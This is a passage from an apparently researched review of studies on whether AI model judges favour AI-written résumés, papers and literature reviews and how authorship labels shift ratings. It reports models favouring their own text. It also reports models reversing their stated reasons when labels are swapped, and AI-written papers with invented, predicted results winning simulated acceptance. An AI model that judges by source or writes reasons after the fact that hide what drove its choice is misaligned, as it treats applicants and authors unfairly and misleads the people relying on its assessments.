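Employers usually choose a few people from a large pool. Xu and colleagues simulated this choice 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own. The judge then ranked four finalists from the ten résumés. An unbiased judge would choose, on average, two finalists with AI summaries.

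Averaged over three judges, résumés with the AI summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobile work. The AI versions took about 2.5 of the four places if 60% is a relative increase, or about 3.5 if it is the difference between the two selection rates. The researchers use "more likely" in the second sense in the paired test.

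The simulation paired each AI-written résumé with a human-written one listing the same qualifications, so it shows how much the writing matters when candidates are otherwise equal. It probably exaggerates the effect when some applicants are plainly better suited to the job. But many applicants for popular jobs are hard to tell apart, and a preference for AI writing would matter most in choosing between them.

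The advantage also depends on how many applicants use AI. In the simulation, half of the résumés had an AI summary. If nearly everyone used AI, most applicants would have no advantage over one another, but the few who wrote their own summaries would still be at a disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for what people would have to pay for a good model just to compete on equal terms.

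### Papers by AI in simulated peer review

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review of scientific papers. The researchers took the keywords from 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics. Another DeepSeek model then played three reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and the area chair who summed up the reviews. The simulation accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

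The researchers first checked the simulated reviewers on 100 other human-written papers, half of which ICLR had accepted. The simulation matched the conference's decision 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of the real reviewers. Both results are well above chance, but the simulation still often differed from the real reviews and decisions.

The AI papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94, a gap of less than 0.3 points. The acceptance threshold lay between the two averages, so the simulation accepted 78% of the AI papers and only 49% of the human ones. Even a small effect of the text on scores can decide many cases if a lot of work scores close to a cutoff.

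Li and colleagues then used a model to revise the rejected papers in response to the reviews and resubmitted them. Every AI paper had been accepted after two rounds of revision, while 5% of the human papers were still rejected after five. The researchers noticed that low-scoring human papers often discussed bias, risk or limitations, among similar subjects. One of the papers that stayed below the acceptance threshold had been accepted at the real ICLR in 2024.

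These papers are not a clean measure of t. Li and colleagues had the AI predict the results of its experiments instead of running them, because running them would have taken too long. A paper with invented results can easily look tidier than one with real data, and a reviewer who sees only the paper may reward it for that. The AI papers also differed in their ideas and methods, not only in their prose.

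Another test in the same work comes closer. The researchers had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. Papers that had averaged 5.69 averaged 5.94 after the model polished 40% of the text. This gain of 0.25 points is nearly as large as the gap between AI and human papers. Low-scoring papers may do better on a second reading by chance, but chance alone would not explain why scores kept rising as the model polished more of the text. Some of the gain could still come from clearer writing.

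The human check covered only the 15 pairs in which the simulated reviewers had most favoured the AI paper. Annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the AI paper in 33.3%. Disagreement was most likely in these pairs, so the result can't represent all 100, but it does show that people did not endorse the largest AI advantages. The researchers found the same general patterns with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a small Gemini 2.5 model as reviewers. In real conference reviews, though, apparent favouritism toward AI-assisted papers is mostly leniency, as a later section explains.

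### Whether newer models keep the preference

The best recent evidence comes from *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared literature reviews by people with reviews by nine AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The judges were 105 people who had written papers on AI, and they were assigned topics they knew. They saw two anonymous drafts side by side and chose the one they would rather use as a starting point, or rated them equally good or both bad.

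The experts preferred the human drafts. Of the 904 matches between AI systems and people that had a winner, AI systems won 208, or 23%. The researchers then gave 500 of the dataset's comparisons to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, which preferred the AI drafts. They report both sets of judgments as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

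| Writer | Rating from experts | Rating from Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

A human draft should beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time on the experts' ratings, but almost never on the model's.

Qwen3-235B ranked the nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts did, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped, so it could tell better AI reviews from worse ones. But it ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten, while the experts ranked them first. It still placed them above GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it did not prefer all AI text to human text.

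This partly answers the objection about the small human baseline, since the people here were experts judging work in their own fields. But the drafts cited different papers and proposed different ideas, so the test doesn't show how much of the model's preference came from style.

Other model judges may share the preference. Qwen3-235B agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from another developer, on about 75% of overall judgments, and with the experts on about 61%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the model had to pick a winner even when the experts had called a tie, and each such case counted as half an agreement. Zhao and colleagues still interpret the agreement between models as a sign of a shared preference for surface polish.

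Studies that Żatuchin reviews also suggest that different models have similar preferences. Wu and colleagues (2026) derived rules for which web page features are preferred by search tools built on Gemini, GPT and Claude, and found that 79% to 84% of the rules were common to all three. Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 model judges pairs of texts of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text while nine marked it down. If models generally share preferences, AI text will keep its advantage even when the writer and the judge use different models.

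The preference depends on the task. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models favoured their own passages when the prompt concerned style, but not when they had to find facts. Some models show no preference for AI prose in blind tests, as the next section describes. The preference has persisted in at least some models from 2025, but none of these experiments tested models released in 2026 on matched texts. Likely causes include that AI prose is predictable to other models, is polished, and lacks the hints of class or nationality that human writing can contain.

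### Reducing the preference

Handing decisions to models would not necessarily help AI work if employers and journals tried to remove the models' preference for it. Xu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this for résumés. In the first, they told the judge not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they had the large model vote alongside two very small ones.

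| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues reported reductions of over 60% in their 2025 conference abstract. In the revised figures, this is about right for the vote but not for the instruction, which worked well only on Llama. With the instruction, GPT-4o would still choose its own summary about 80% of the time.

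The vote is less impressive than it looks, because adding two judges that pick at random would halve the large model's bias without making anyone's judgment fairer. The two would agree half the time, and whenever they agreed they would decide the result. The small models in this experiment had little preference for their own text, but they may also have been poor at judging résumés. An employer who used them could lose some of the large model's ability to recognise a strong applicant.

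Examples of human judgment may work better. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B past comparisons by experts on similar topics, along with research suggestions from human drafts. The correlation between its ranking of writers and the experts' ranking rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Randomly chosen examples helped less. For this to work, people have to judge a good sample of the work first, and the researchers warn that a model could also learn the experts' preference for familiar styles and fashionable topics.

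## The case that models also mark work down once told AI made it

According to the third view, the difference between people and models largely disappears when both see the same label. Models then also apply a disclosure penalty (p), which can be larger than their preference for the text (t). If so, letting models decide would help AI-made work mainly where its origin stays hidden.

### The same labels for people and models

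Haverals and Martin made the most direct comparison by giving thirteen models from eight developers the same Queneau test as the 556 people. The labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". In a second experiment, the thirteen models and GPT-4 each wrote versions of all thirty exercises. Each model then judged Queneau's passages against all fourteen models' versions, including its own.

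The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage.

| Labels | People, GPT-4's passages | 13 models, GPT-4's passages | 14 models, passages by all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Open | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |

In the first experiment, people preferred the AI passages when authorship was hidden. The models had no overall preference, unlike with product descriptions, where models chose GPT-4's versions 89% of the time. Once the models saw the true authors, they chose GPT-4's passages less than a third of the time, a drop of 19.6 percentage points from the blind condition, compared with 7.5 points for people. The gap between true and swapped labels was 34.3 points for models and 13.7 for people.

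All thirteen models had a larger gap than the human average, so the result was not produced by a few extreme models. Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest gap, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the group, had the largest. Leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo barely changed the comparison with people.

The second experiment, with 17,596 judgments, shows that the effect is not limited to GPT-4's writing. The gap was smaller, at 25.8 points, but still nearly twice the human gap. It ranged from 70 points in favour of the human label to 7 points in favour of the AI label across the 196 combinations of judge and writer. This time the models slightly preferred the AI passages when judging blind, but clearly preferred Queneau's when shown the true labels. A positive t and a larger p gave a negative net effect, as the third view predicts.

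Respect for Queneau can't explain most of the models' reaction, because the reaction was about as strong with the plain labels mentioned earlier and with a pair that favoured the AI ("written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human").

### Reversed reasons

The models also gave a short reason for each choice, and swapping the labels often reversed these reasons. Queneau's science-fiction exercise is full of invented words such as "astrohelicoptering", while GPT-4's version moves the bus story to a space station. With true labels, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Queneau's passage, praised its alien vocabulary and called GPT-4's shuttles and zero gravity superficial. With the labels swapped, it chose GPT-4's passage for its "realistic details" and called Queneau's invented words "excessive".

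Swapping the labels changed the choice in 32.5% of the 5,846 such pairs in the second experiment. Haverals and Martin checked on a sample that two people could apply the same scheme for sorting the reasons by type, then had three other models sort them. When a model discussed vocabulary under both sets of labels, it used the argument to favour a different passage 31% of the time. Arguments about following a formal rule switched almost as often, but arguments about clarity switched only 9% of the time. Depending on the type of argument, 85% to 97% of the switches favoured whichever passage carried the human label.

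These reasons add little evidence of bias beyond the choices themselves, because the models wrote them after choosing and the arguments almost never switched unless the choice did. They matter more for detecting the penalty, which is hard to spot in a model's explanation because the explanation looks like an assessment of the prose. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) reportedly found the same problem in a different task, where models preferred answers labeled as expert or human to those labeled as AI but did not mention the label in their explanations.

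### Choices and ratings

A small penalty can change many choices if the judge sees little difference between the two texts, so a gap of 34 points doesn't necessarily show a strong dislike of AI work. A judge who rates both passages 7.0 and takes off 0.1 for an AI label will pick the human passage every time. Another judge, who rates the AI passage 7.0 and the human one 6.0, will still pick the AI passage after taking off 0.8 for the label.

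The choice rates don't show that models are 2.5 times as biased against AI work as people are. The models may have judged the passages to be closer in quality than people did. The label also appeared in the models' prompt right before each passage, whereas a person can skim past it.

In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong, Guo and colleagues asked 1,970 people to read the same human-written health news article. Some participants also saw a line stating that AI tools had helped create it. They all rated the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality, and how likely they were to share it, on seven-point scales. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, rated the same article 1,260 times each.

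The disclosure slightly lowered ratings from both people and models. GPT-4o-mini took off 0.11 points and Qwen 0.13, and the human penalty was also under 0.15. This is good support for the claim that people and models react alike, and because the comparison article carried no label about AI, the drop is due to the disclosure alone. But the study tested only one article, and thousands of ratings make the estimate for that article more precise without showing what would happen with another. About a fifth of the people misremembered whether they had seen the disclosure, so the penalty among those who noticed it may have been larger.

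Cheong and colleagues also varied the author's photo, name and biography. Without a disclosure of AI help, GPT-4o-mini rated the article 0.14 points higher under a Black author than under an Asian one, and Qwen rated it 0.13 points higher under a woman than under a man. Most of these differences disappeared with the disclosure. The researchers found no such pattern in people's ratings. A model judge's penalty may therefore be larger for some authors than for others, even when the average penalty is small.

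*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that models scored texts slightly higher when the filename named a person as the author than when it named a language model. The effect of a label also varied with context, often by more than this general preference. A text often scored lower with an uninformative filename than with either a human or an AI one. In those cases p would be negative, even though the judge prefers human authors to AI ones.

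### How much of the work AI did

Most of these labels don't show how much AI contributed. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested different levels of disclosed AI use in scientific papers. From 2027, ICLR requires every submission to include a section on how the authors used AI. The researchers took 150 real submissions and made up to nine versions of each, changing only the text of that section. The disclosed AI use ranged from none, to help with writing, code or research, to an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments, to an AI that had done everything.

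Six AI reviewers then rated the papers, producing 23,652 reviews. Five were recent language models from Anthropic and Google. The sixth, Jev, is a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. Ratings ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The language models gave their ratings either directly or after writing a full review.

Leysen and colleagues found no significant penalty for AI assistance. When AI had helped with writing, code or research, average ratings ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.13 points higher than with no AI use, and the 95% intervals make a penalty of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. To save money, they tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on only the writing version of these three. The table shows the results when AI had done more of the work.

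| Reviewer | AI agent: rating only | AI agent: after a review | AI author: rating only | AI author: after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, most likely rating | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
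| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

All six reviewer models rated papers lower when told that an AI agent had written them, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, but the penalty was statistically significant only for Jev, Sonnet and Argon. The largest penalty, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, shrank to 0.51 points when the model wrote a review first. Writing the review may have led it to base its rating more on the paper itself, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's penalty did not shrink similarly when it wrote one.

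People seem to make a similar distinction. In earlier experiments, they judged AI-generated writing more harshly than AI-edited writing. Leysen and colleagues also cite Altay and Gilardi (2024) as evidence that an "AI-generated" label hurts a headline mainly because readers assume AI did all the work. If models do the same, most authors who disclose AI use would face little penalty from an AI reviewer, because only 24 of the 160 real disclosure statements the researchers read described AI doing research work largely on its own, and none described an AI author.

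Two features of the design could make the penalties look larger than they are. The comparison paper stated that its authors had used no AI, so the differences may include some credit for that claim. Also, among the statements describing AI use, only the one about the AI author left out that the authors took responsibility for the content. A reviewer could reasonably object to a paper that nobody vouches for, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

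The effect also depends on which AI is named. Jev's average rating, weighted by its probabilities, fell by 0.73 points when the agent was ChatGPT but by only about 0.3 when it was Claude or Gemini. Leysen and colleagues also cite Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), who found that crediting a text to Claude raised its scores and crediting it to Gemini lowered them, whichever model had written it.

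Leysen and colleagues consider the penalty for an agent a bias, because the reviewers took off points without finding anything wrong in the paper. They compare it to marking a paper down because a master's student collected the data. This seems hasty, since a reviewer who can't rerun the experiments has to rely partly on who ran them, and AI agents sometimes invent results. But the papers here were real submissions whose content hadn't changed, so any paper with sound experiments lost points it should have kept.

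### From a lower rating to a rejection

A drop of 0.1 or 0.5 points matters to an author only if it changes the decision. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer rates all 150 papers and the top 27.4% are accepted, matching ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate. At first, every paper stated that its authors used no AI. They then changed one accepted paper to disclose that an AI agent did much of the work, and checked whether its new rating would still be high enough for acceptance.

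AI reviewers are inconsistent, so they would reject some accepted papers on a second reading anyway. The researchers measured this baseline by having each reviewer rate the same paper twice with the same statement, and counted only the rejections above it. Among the reviewers with a significant penalty for the agent, disclosure raised the rejection rate for accepted papers by 8 to 18 percentage points.

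The average penalty was a poor predictor of the increase in rejections. When asked only for a rating, Sonnet took off 0.19 points on average and Argon 0.48, yet Sonnet's rejection rate rose by 18 percentage points and Argon's by 16. Sonnet lowered its rating for only 20 of the 150 papers and raised it for 2, but a paper that drops a whole step on a six-step scale can easily go from accepted to rejected.

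The granularity of the reviewer's scores can matter even more. Jev's probabilities can give two different scores for the same paper. One is the most likely rating, and the other is the expected rating, which is the average of all six possible ratings weighted by their probabilities.

| Statement | Weak accept (6) | Accept (8) | Strong accept (10) | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
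| No AI use | 10% | 60% | 30% | 8 | 8.4 |
| AI agent | 20% | 60% | 20% | 8 | 8.0 |

The agent statement lowered Jev's expected rating for 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average. Many accepted papers were only just above the cutoff, so this small drop raised the rejection rate by 77 percentage points. The most likely rating usually didn't change, so when it was used to decide on the same reviews, the rejection rate rose by only 13 points.

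No conference review form distinguishes a rating of 8.0 from one of 8.4, so the 77% figure is hypothetical. But if an employer ranks applicants by a model's score out of 100, that score is much closer to Jev's expected rating than to a six-step scale. Fine scores help separate strong candidates, but they also allow a small bias to place one above another.

The simulation also assumes that only one author discloses. If every author did and every paper lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same and nobody would lose a place because of the penalty. In practice, some papers would lose more than others. The work is preliminary in other ways too. Leysen and colleagues used one wording for each level of AI use, tested no OpenAI models, and ran the language models with little reasoning. Real conferences also combine several reviews.

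### A test in which labels moved people more

The clearest evidence against this view comes from *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), in which 505 Americans rated the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Each participant read 32 comments, either all with the same label or all with none. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels.

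People gave the sound comments similar ratings whatever the label. For the fallacious ones, the label made a large difference.

| Label | People's average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The models' ratings hardly changed from label to label, and Nahar and colleagues found no reliable difference between any two. The result held when they asked the models to reason step by step or answer as experts, and when they tried two smaller open models.

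Comments with an AI label did no worse than comments without one, so this is not evidence that people penalise AI more. People gave extra credit to bad arguments they thought came from a person, and AI help did not reduce that credit as long as the label put the person first. They also finished about three minutes sooner when the label put a person first, so they may have read less carefully.

The unlabelled ratings were about as low as the AI-labelled ones, perhaps because participants in January 2026 already suspected that AI wrote anonymous comments. The 0.8-point gap between the human and AI labels, on a five-point scale, is far larger than the other label effects on people's ratings of work, so the experiment is worth repeating.

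The use of newer models can't fully explain the conflict with the Queneau experiment, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both studies. Labels changed its choices between literary passages but did not reliably change its ratings of arguments.

One possible reason is that style is a matter of taste, which gives a judge more room to use the label, while whether an argument contains a fallacy doesn't depend on who wrote it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment in which both people and models trusted the same content more when it was labeled as human, but trust is a judgment about the source. Nahar and colleagues suggest that a model's reaction to labels depends on the task.

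However, models in the Queneau experiment favored work credited to a person even when they had an objective standard to judge it by. One exercise is a lipogram that bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. The models chose that version in 11 of 38 judgments when they knew GPT-4 had written it, and in 23 of 36 when the label credited a person. People did the opposite, choosing it in 12 of 31 judgments when they knew GPT-4 had written it and in 6 of 33 when the label credited a person. The samples are small, but they suggest that models can overlook even countable mistakes when they believe a person made them.

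The format of the test may matter at least as much. Haverals and Martin put a human label and an AI label side by side and made the judge choose, so the labels were an obvious way to break a near tie. Nahar and colleagues showed models one comment at a time, Cheong and colleagues showed them a single article, and both found small or undetectable effects. Leysen and colleagues also showed one paper at a time, and found large penalties mostly when AI had done everything. If this pattern holds, a model that ranks labelled work in pairs will penalise AI work more visibly than one that scores each piece alone.

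### Whether models learned the attitude from people

Haverals and Martin think that models learned the penalty from people, and suggest two ways they could have. Models train on human writing, in which phrases such as "AI-generated" often appear near complaints and corrections. Developers then train them further by rewarding answers that people like, which may teach a model to defer to human judgment and repeat attitudes that users are likely to hold. Either would explain why models from so many developers show the same penalty.

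The explanation is plausible but untested, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. The thirteen models reacted most to labels on the Cockney and abusive exercises, while people reacted most to labels on one about touch and one about the colours of the rainbow. Cheong's models had racial and gender preferences that people in the same experiment did not. People in Nahar's experiment gave human comments a large bonus that the models did not. Models may have learned the general attitude without the details, but then almost any penalty would count as support for the explanation.

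Chae and colleagues report results that are harder to explain as a learned bias against AI. Most of the models they tested raised their scores when a label credited the work to the model itself and lowered them when it credited another model, although some did only one of the two. Both labels identify the work as AI-made, so a model that had simply learned to mark down AI work should have lowered its scores for both. A follow-up with research proposals also found that labels changed the scores, but the direction depended on which quality the models were rating. Models may also have learned the human tendency to think highly of one's own work.

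There are at least two other explanations for the penalty. A model may treat an AI label as evidence of low quality because much of the AI text described in its training data was poor, in which case the penalty would be a reasonable but outdated guess. Or it may infer that a user who mentions the author wants the author taken into account, in which case the penalty would be partly a product of the experiment.

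Researchers could separate some of these explanations by testing the same model before and after its training on human preferences. If the penalty appeared only after that training, this would suggest that the feedback caused it. A penalty already present beforehand would have come from the text the model first learned from. Researchers could also tell the model that the label was assigned at random. If the model was only using the label to estimate quality, the penalty should disappear.

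The cause of the penalty affects how long it is likely to last. A developer who knew the cause could try to train the penalty out of the next version of a model, which nobody can do with human readers. Without that training, models that learned the attitude from people would probably keep it for as long as people's writing expresses it.

### Testing who penalises AI work more

These experiments don't establish whether people or models penalize AI work more. Cheong and colleagues used the same ratings for people and models, but tested only one article and two small models. Haverals and Martin measured the penalty through choices between passages, and those choices depend on how similar the passages seem. Nahar and colleagues found almost no penalty in either group. Leysen and colleagues used current models and real work, but had no human reviewers. They know of no experiment on whether an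 AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating, and suggest giving people the same papers.

Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026) in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts written by people, by a language model, and by people with a model's edits. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than did experts who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version. If human reviewers of whole papers also don't penalize disclosed AI work, AI reviewers may turn out to judge it more strictly than humans do.

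A good test would use many works of several kinds, because literature and logic have given such different results. Each judge would see one work at a time, with either no label or a label saying it had a human author, AI help or an AI author, chosen at random. People and current models would answer the same question on the same scale, and the people would say afterwards what label they remembered.

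Comparing p in points would not be enough, because some judges use much more of the scale than others. In Leysen's experiment, Jev, Flash and Pro rated almost every paper as worth accepting. Where ratings are that close together, a small deduction can send a paper from the top of the list to the bottom. A fairer measure divides the penalty by how much the judge's ratings usually vary from one work to the next:

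relative penalty = p ÷ standard deviation of the judge's unlabelled ratings across works

Suppose a human reviewer takes off 0.8 points for an AI label and a model takes off 0.4, and their ratings have standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.4. Dividing each deduction by the standard deviation gives relative penalties of 0.5 and 1.0. The model deducts fewer points, but its deduction moves the paper further down the ranking. The third view holds only if the relative penalties are similar in both groups, or larger in models, across most kinds of work. If the models' penalty is close to zero whenever they judge one work at a time and the human penalty is not, then people and models do differ, and the large effect in the Queneau experiment came mostly from putting the two labels side by side.

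## Whether judges are told that AI was used

Experimenters can make sure that a judge knows about AI use, but outside experiments, someone can submit a cover letter or paper without disclosing it. Human judges who aren't told and don't suspect AI use won't penalize it, so nothing offsets any preference that models have for AI text.

The first view therefore depends on people learning or guessing where the work came from, and the third depends on the models receiving that information. The second view does not depend on either condition.

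### How often authors disclose AI use

The best records come from scientific publishing, where disclosure rates vary widely. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, used a language model to search 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and found AI-use statements in 64% of them. At EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, 40% of accepted papers had such a statement. But He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 75,172 journal papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate was rising but had reached only 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

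Some of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments, while some journals collect the statement in a cover letter or the submission system. Their ratio is also rough, because it divides an estimated share of AI content by a share of papers. But the gap is so large that counting alone probably doesn't explain it. ICLR encouraged a separate section for the statement, in a field where using AI is ordinary, and that probably made a big difference.

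The 64% doesn't measure compliance either, because nobody knows how many authors used AI. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 816 academic authors, 81% of whom had used language models somewhere in their research. If the same share of ICLR papers involved AI, about four in five of those papers disclosed it. AI use at ICLR was probably higher than in the earlier survey, so the true share that disclosed it may well be lower.

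A statement can also mislead the judge. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, 16.1% mentioned code and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. When Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists which uses authors should disclose, the respondents cared most about synthetic data, theories and hypotheses, and put editing near the bottom. The same statement, limiting AI's role to language, appeared word for word in 95 submissions. Shared authors did not explain the repetition, so the people who submitted it can hardly all have been describing their own work. Still, most authors may use AI mainly for polishing.

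### What venues and the law require

Most leading journals already require disclosure of AI use. In He and Bu's sample of 5,114 journals, 3,556 required it in January 2025 and nearly 800 more did by October, for a total of about 85%. The rules may have had little effect. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so disclosure was no more common there than chance would predict. This comparison is crude because it sets a share of papers against a share of journals. Some policies may also have been too new to affect papers already submitted.

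In computer science, 35 of the 65 conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi checked have disclosure policies, and most borrow from the field's professional societies. None of the four main societies specifies which details a disclosure statement must contain. From 2027, ICLR requires authors to include a section on their AI use, but it still relies on them to describe that use accurately.

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect a week earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. It did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies whose generative systems were on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as AI-made, as Usercentrics' *The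 EU AI Act Deal* explains.

These duties barely affect the decisions discussed here. The duty to tell readers about AI text covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and text under human editorial control is exempt. This duty would not normally apply to a cover letter, a product description or a paper under review. The marking duty is broader, but the mark only has to be machine-readable. In principle, screening software could detect AI text that a human reader would think a person wrote, if the mark survived copying and editing.

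### What people assume when nobody tells them

People who are told nothing about AI use may not think of it at all. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT had written every version. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email, another that a chatbot had, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about who wrote it. All participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into a standardised score with an average near zero.

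| What readers knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers who were told nothing about AI use viewed Alex as favorably as those who knew Alex had written every word, even though 46% of the participants had used AI for their own messages in the previous two weeks. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar reports that even heavy AI users were no more suspicious by default. The research included a second experiment and covered more than 1,300 people in total.

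The scores also show how much suspicion a reminder creates. If readers who are unsure average the two certain cases, weighted by how likely they think each is, then:

implied suspicion = (human score − unsure score) ÷ (human score − AI score)

With the rounded scores, this is 0.26 ÷ 1.33, or about 20%, and Zhu and Molnar's exact figure is 19.4%. For the cover letter it was 14.3%. For readers who had no reminder it was about zero, so a sender who used AI and didn't say so avoided the whole penalty.

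These were imaginary emails, and the scores measure the penalty on the person, which seems to be larger than the penalty on the work. The data are from late 2024, and just over a year later, readers in the news-comment experiment by Nahar and colleagues did seem to suspect AI without a label. Suspicion may have grown in between, or people may trust an email from a named sender more than an anonymous comment.

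Even readers who suspect AI use have trouble identifying it. Akpinar and colleagues showed research abstracts to people with machine-learning experience and asked 33 of them to guess whether each abstract was human-written, AI-written or human-written with AI edits. They were right 35 times out of 98, close to the one in three expected from random guessing. They recognised only 3 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts and attributed 20 to a person alone. One reader praised an AI abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher", and another blamed an AI for phrases that a person had written. The AI abstracts came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, so readers would probably do no better with a current one.

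If readers can't tell which work is AI-made, their suspicion lowers the marks of human and AI work about equally, so t still determines the ranking. The first view therefore holds only if AI use is disclosed or readers detect it much better than people have so far.

### When disclosure raises ratings

In the same experiment, readers who knew how much AI had contributed rated the abstracts higher than readers who had to guess, which is a counterexample to the human penalty for disclosed AI work. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

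| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues then showed readers all three versions of an abstract. Readers who knew whether AI had been used chose the edited version 55% of the time, while those who had to guess had no clear favourite.

The readers' comments suggest a reason. Readers who weren't told about the AI use looked for odd phrasing and other signs of a machine, while those who were told discussed whether the abstract gave enough results. Knowing that a colleague had used AI for the language may have kept readers from being distracted by wondering whether AI was involved.

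The experiment is a good counterexample for AI editing, but a poor one for fully AI-written abstracts. Disclosure raised trust in those abstracts by only 0.03 points, compared with 0.40 for the human ones, so they went from 0.13 points ahead of the human abstracts to 0.23 behind. Their own rating didn't fall, so p was not positive, but they would still have ranked below the human abstracts in a competition where every entry was truthfully labeled.

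It is also small, with 69 participants, and the significance tests for the ratings compare each average with zero instead of comparing the two groups. The researchers had asked the readers without information to guess AI's role, so these readers were already thinking about AI, like Zhu and Molnar's readers who knew that either a person or AI could have written the email. Saying nothing about AI use probably makes people suspicious mainly when they already have AI in mind, as reviewers at a machine-learning conference surely do and the recipient of a thank-you note may not.

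### When hiding AI use pays

An author who expects a penalty has a reason to say nothing. In simple terms, hiding pays when:

penalty avoided > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

In the second bonus experiment by Kim and colleagues, not disclosing AI use was worth 99 cents of an average bonus of $3.27. If a worker who is caught loses the whole bonus, hiding AI use pays as long as the chance of being caught is below about 30%. The threshold would be lower if being caught also meant losing future work, but people who can't recognise AI text won't catch many workers without help.

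Detection software may help less than it seems. He and Bu's method estimates AI use across large groups of papers and can't establish whether one author used it. Harsh punishment is also risky when the evidence is poor. Akpinar and colleagues describe a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled after faculty judged that some exam answers resembled ChatGPT's. The student denied using AI for anything beyond checking grammar. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an honest disclosure can offer some protection, because an author can refer to it if a detector overestimates their AI use.

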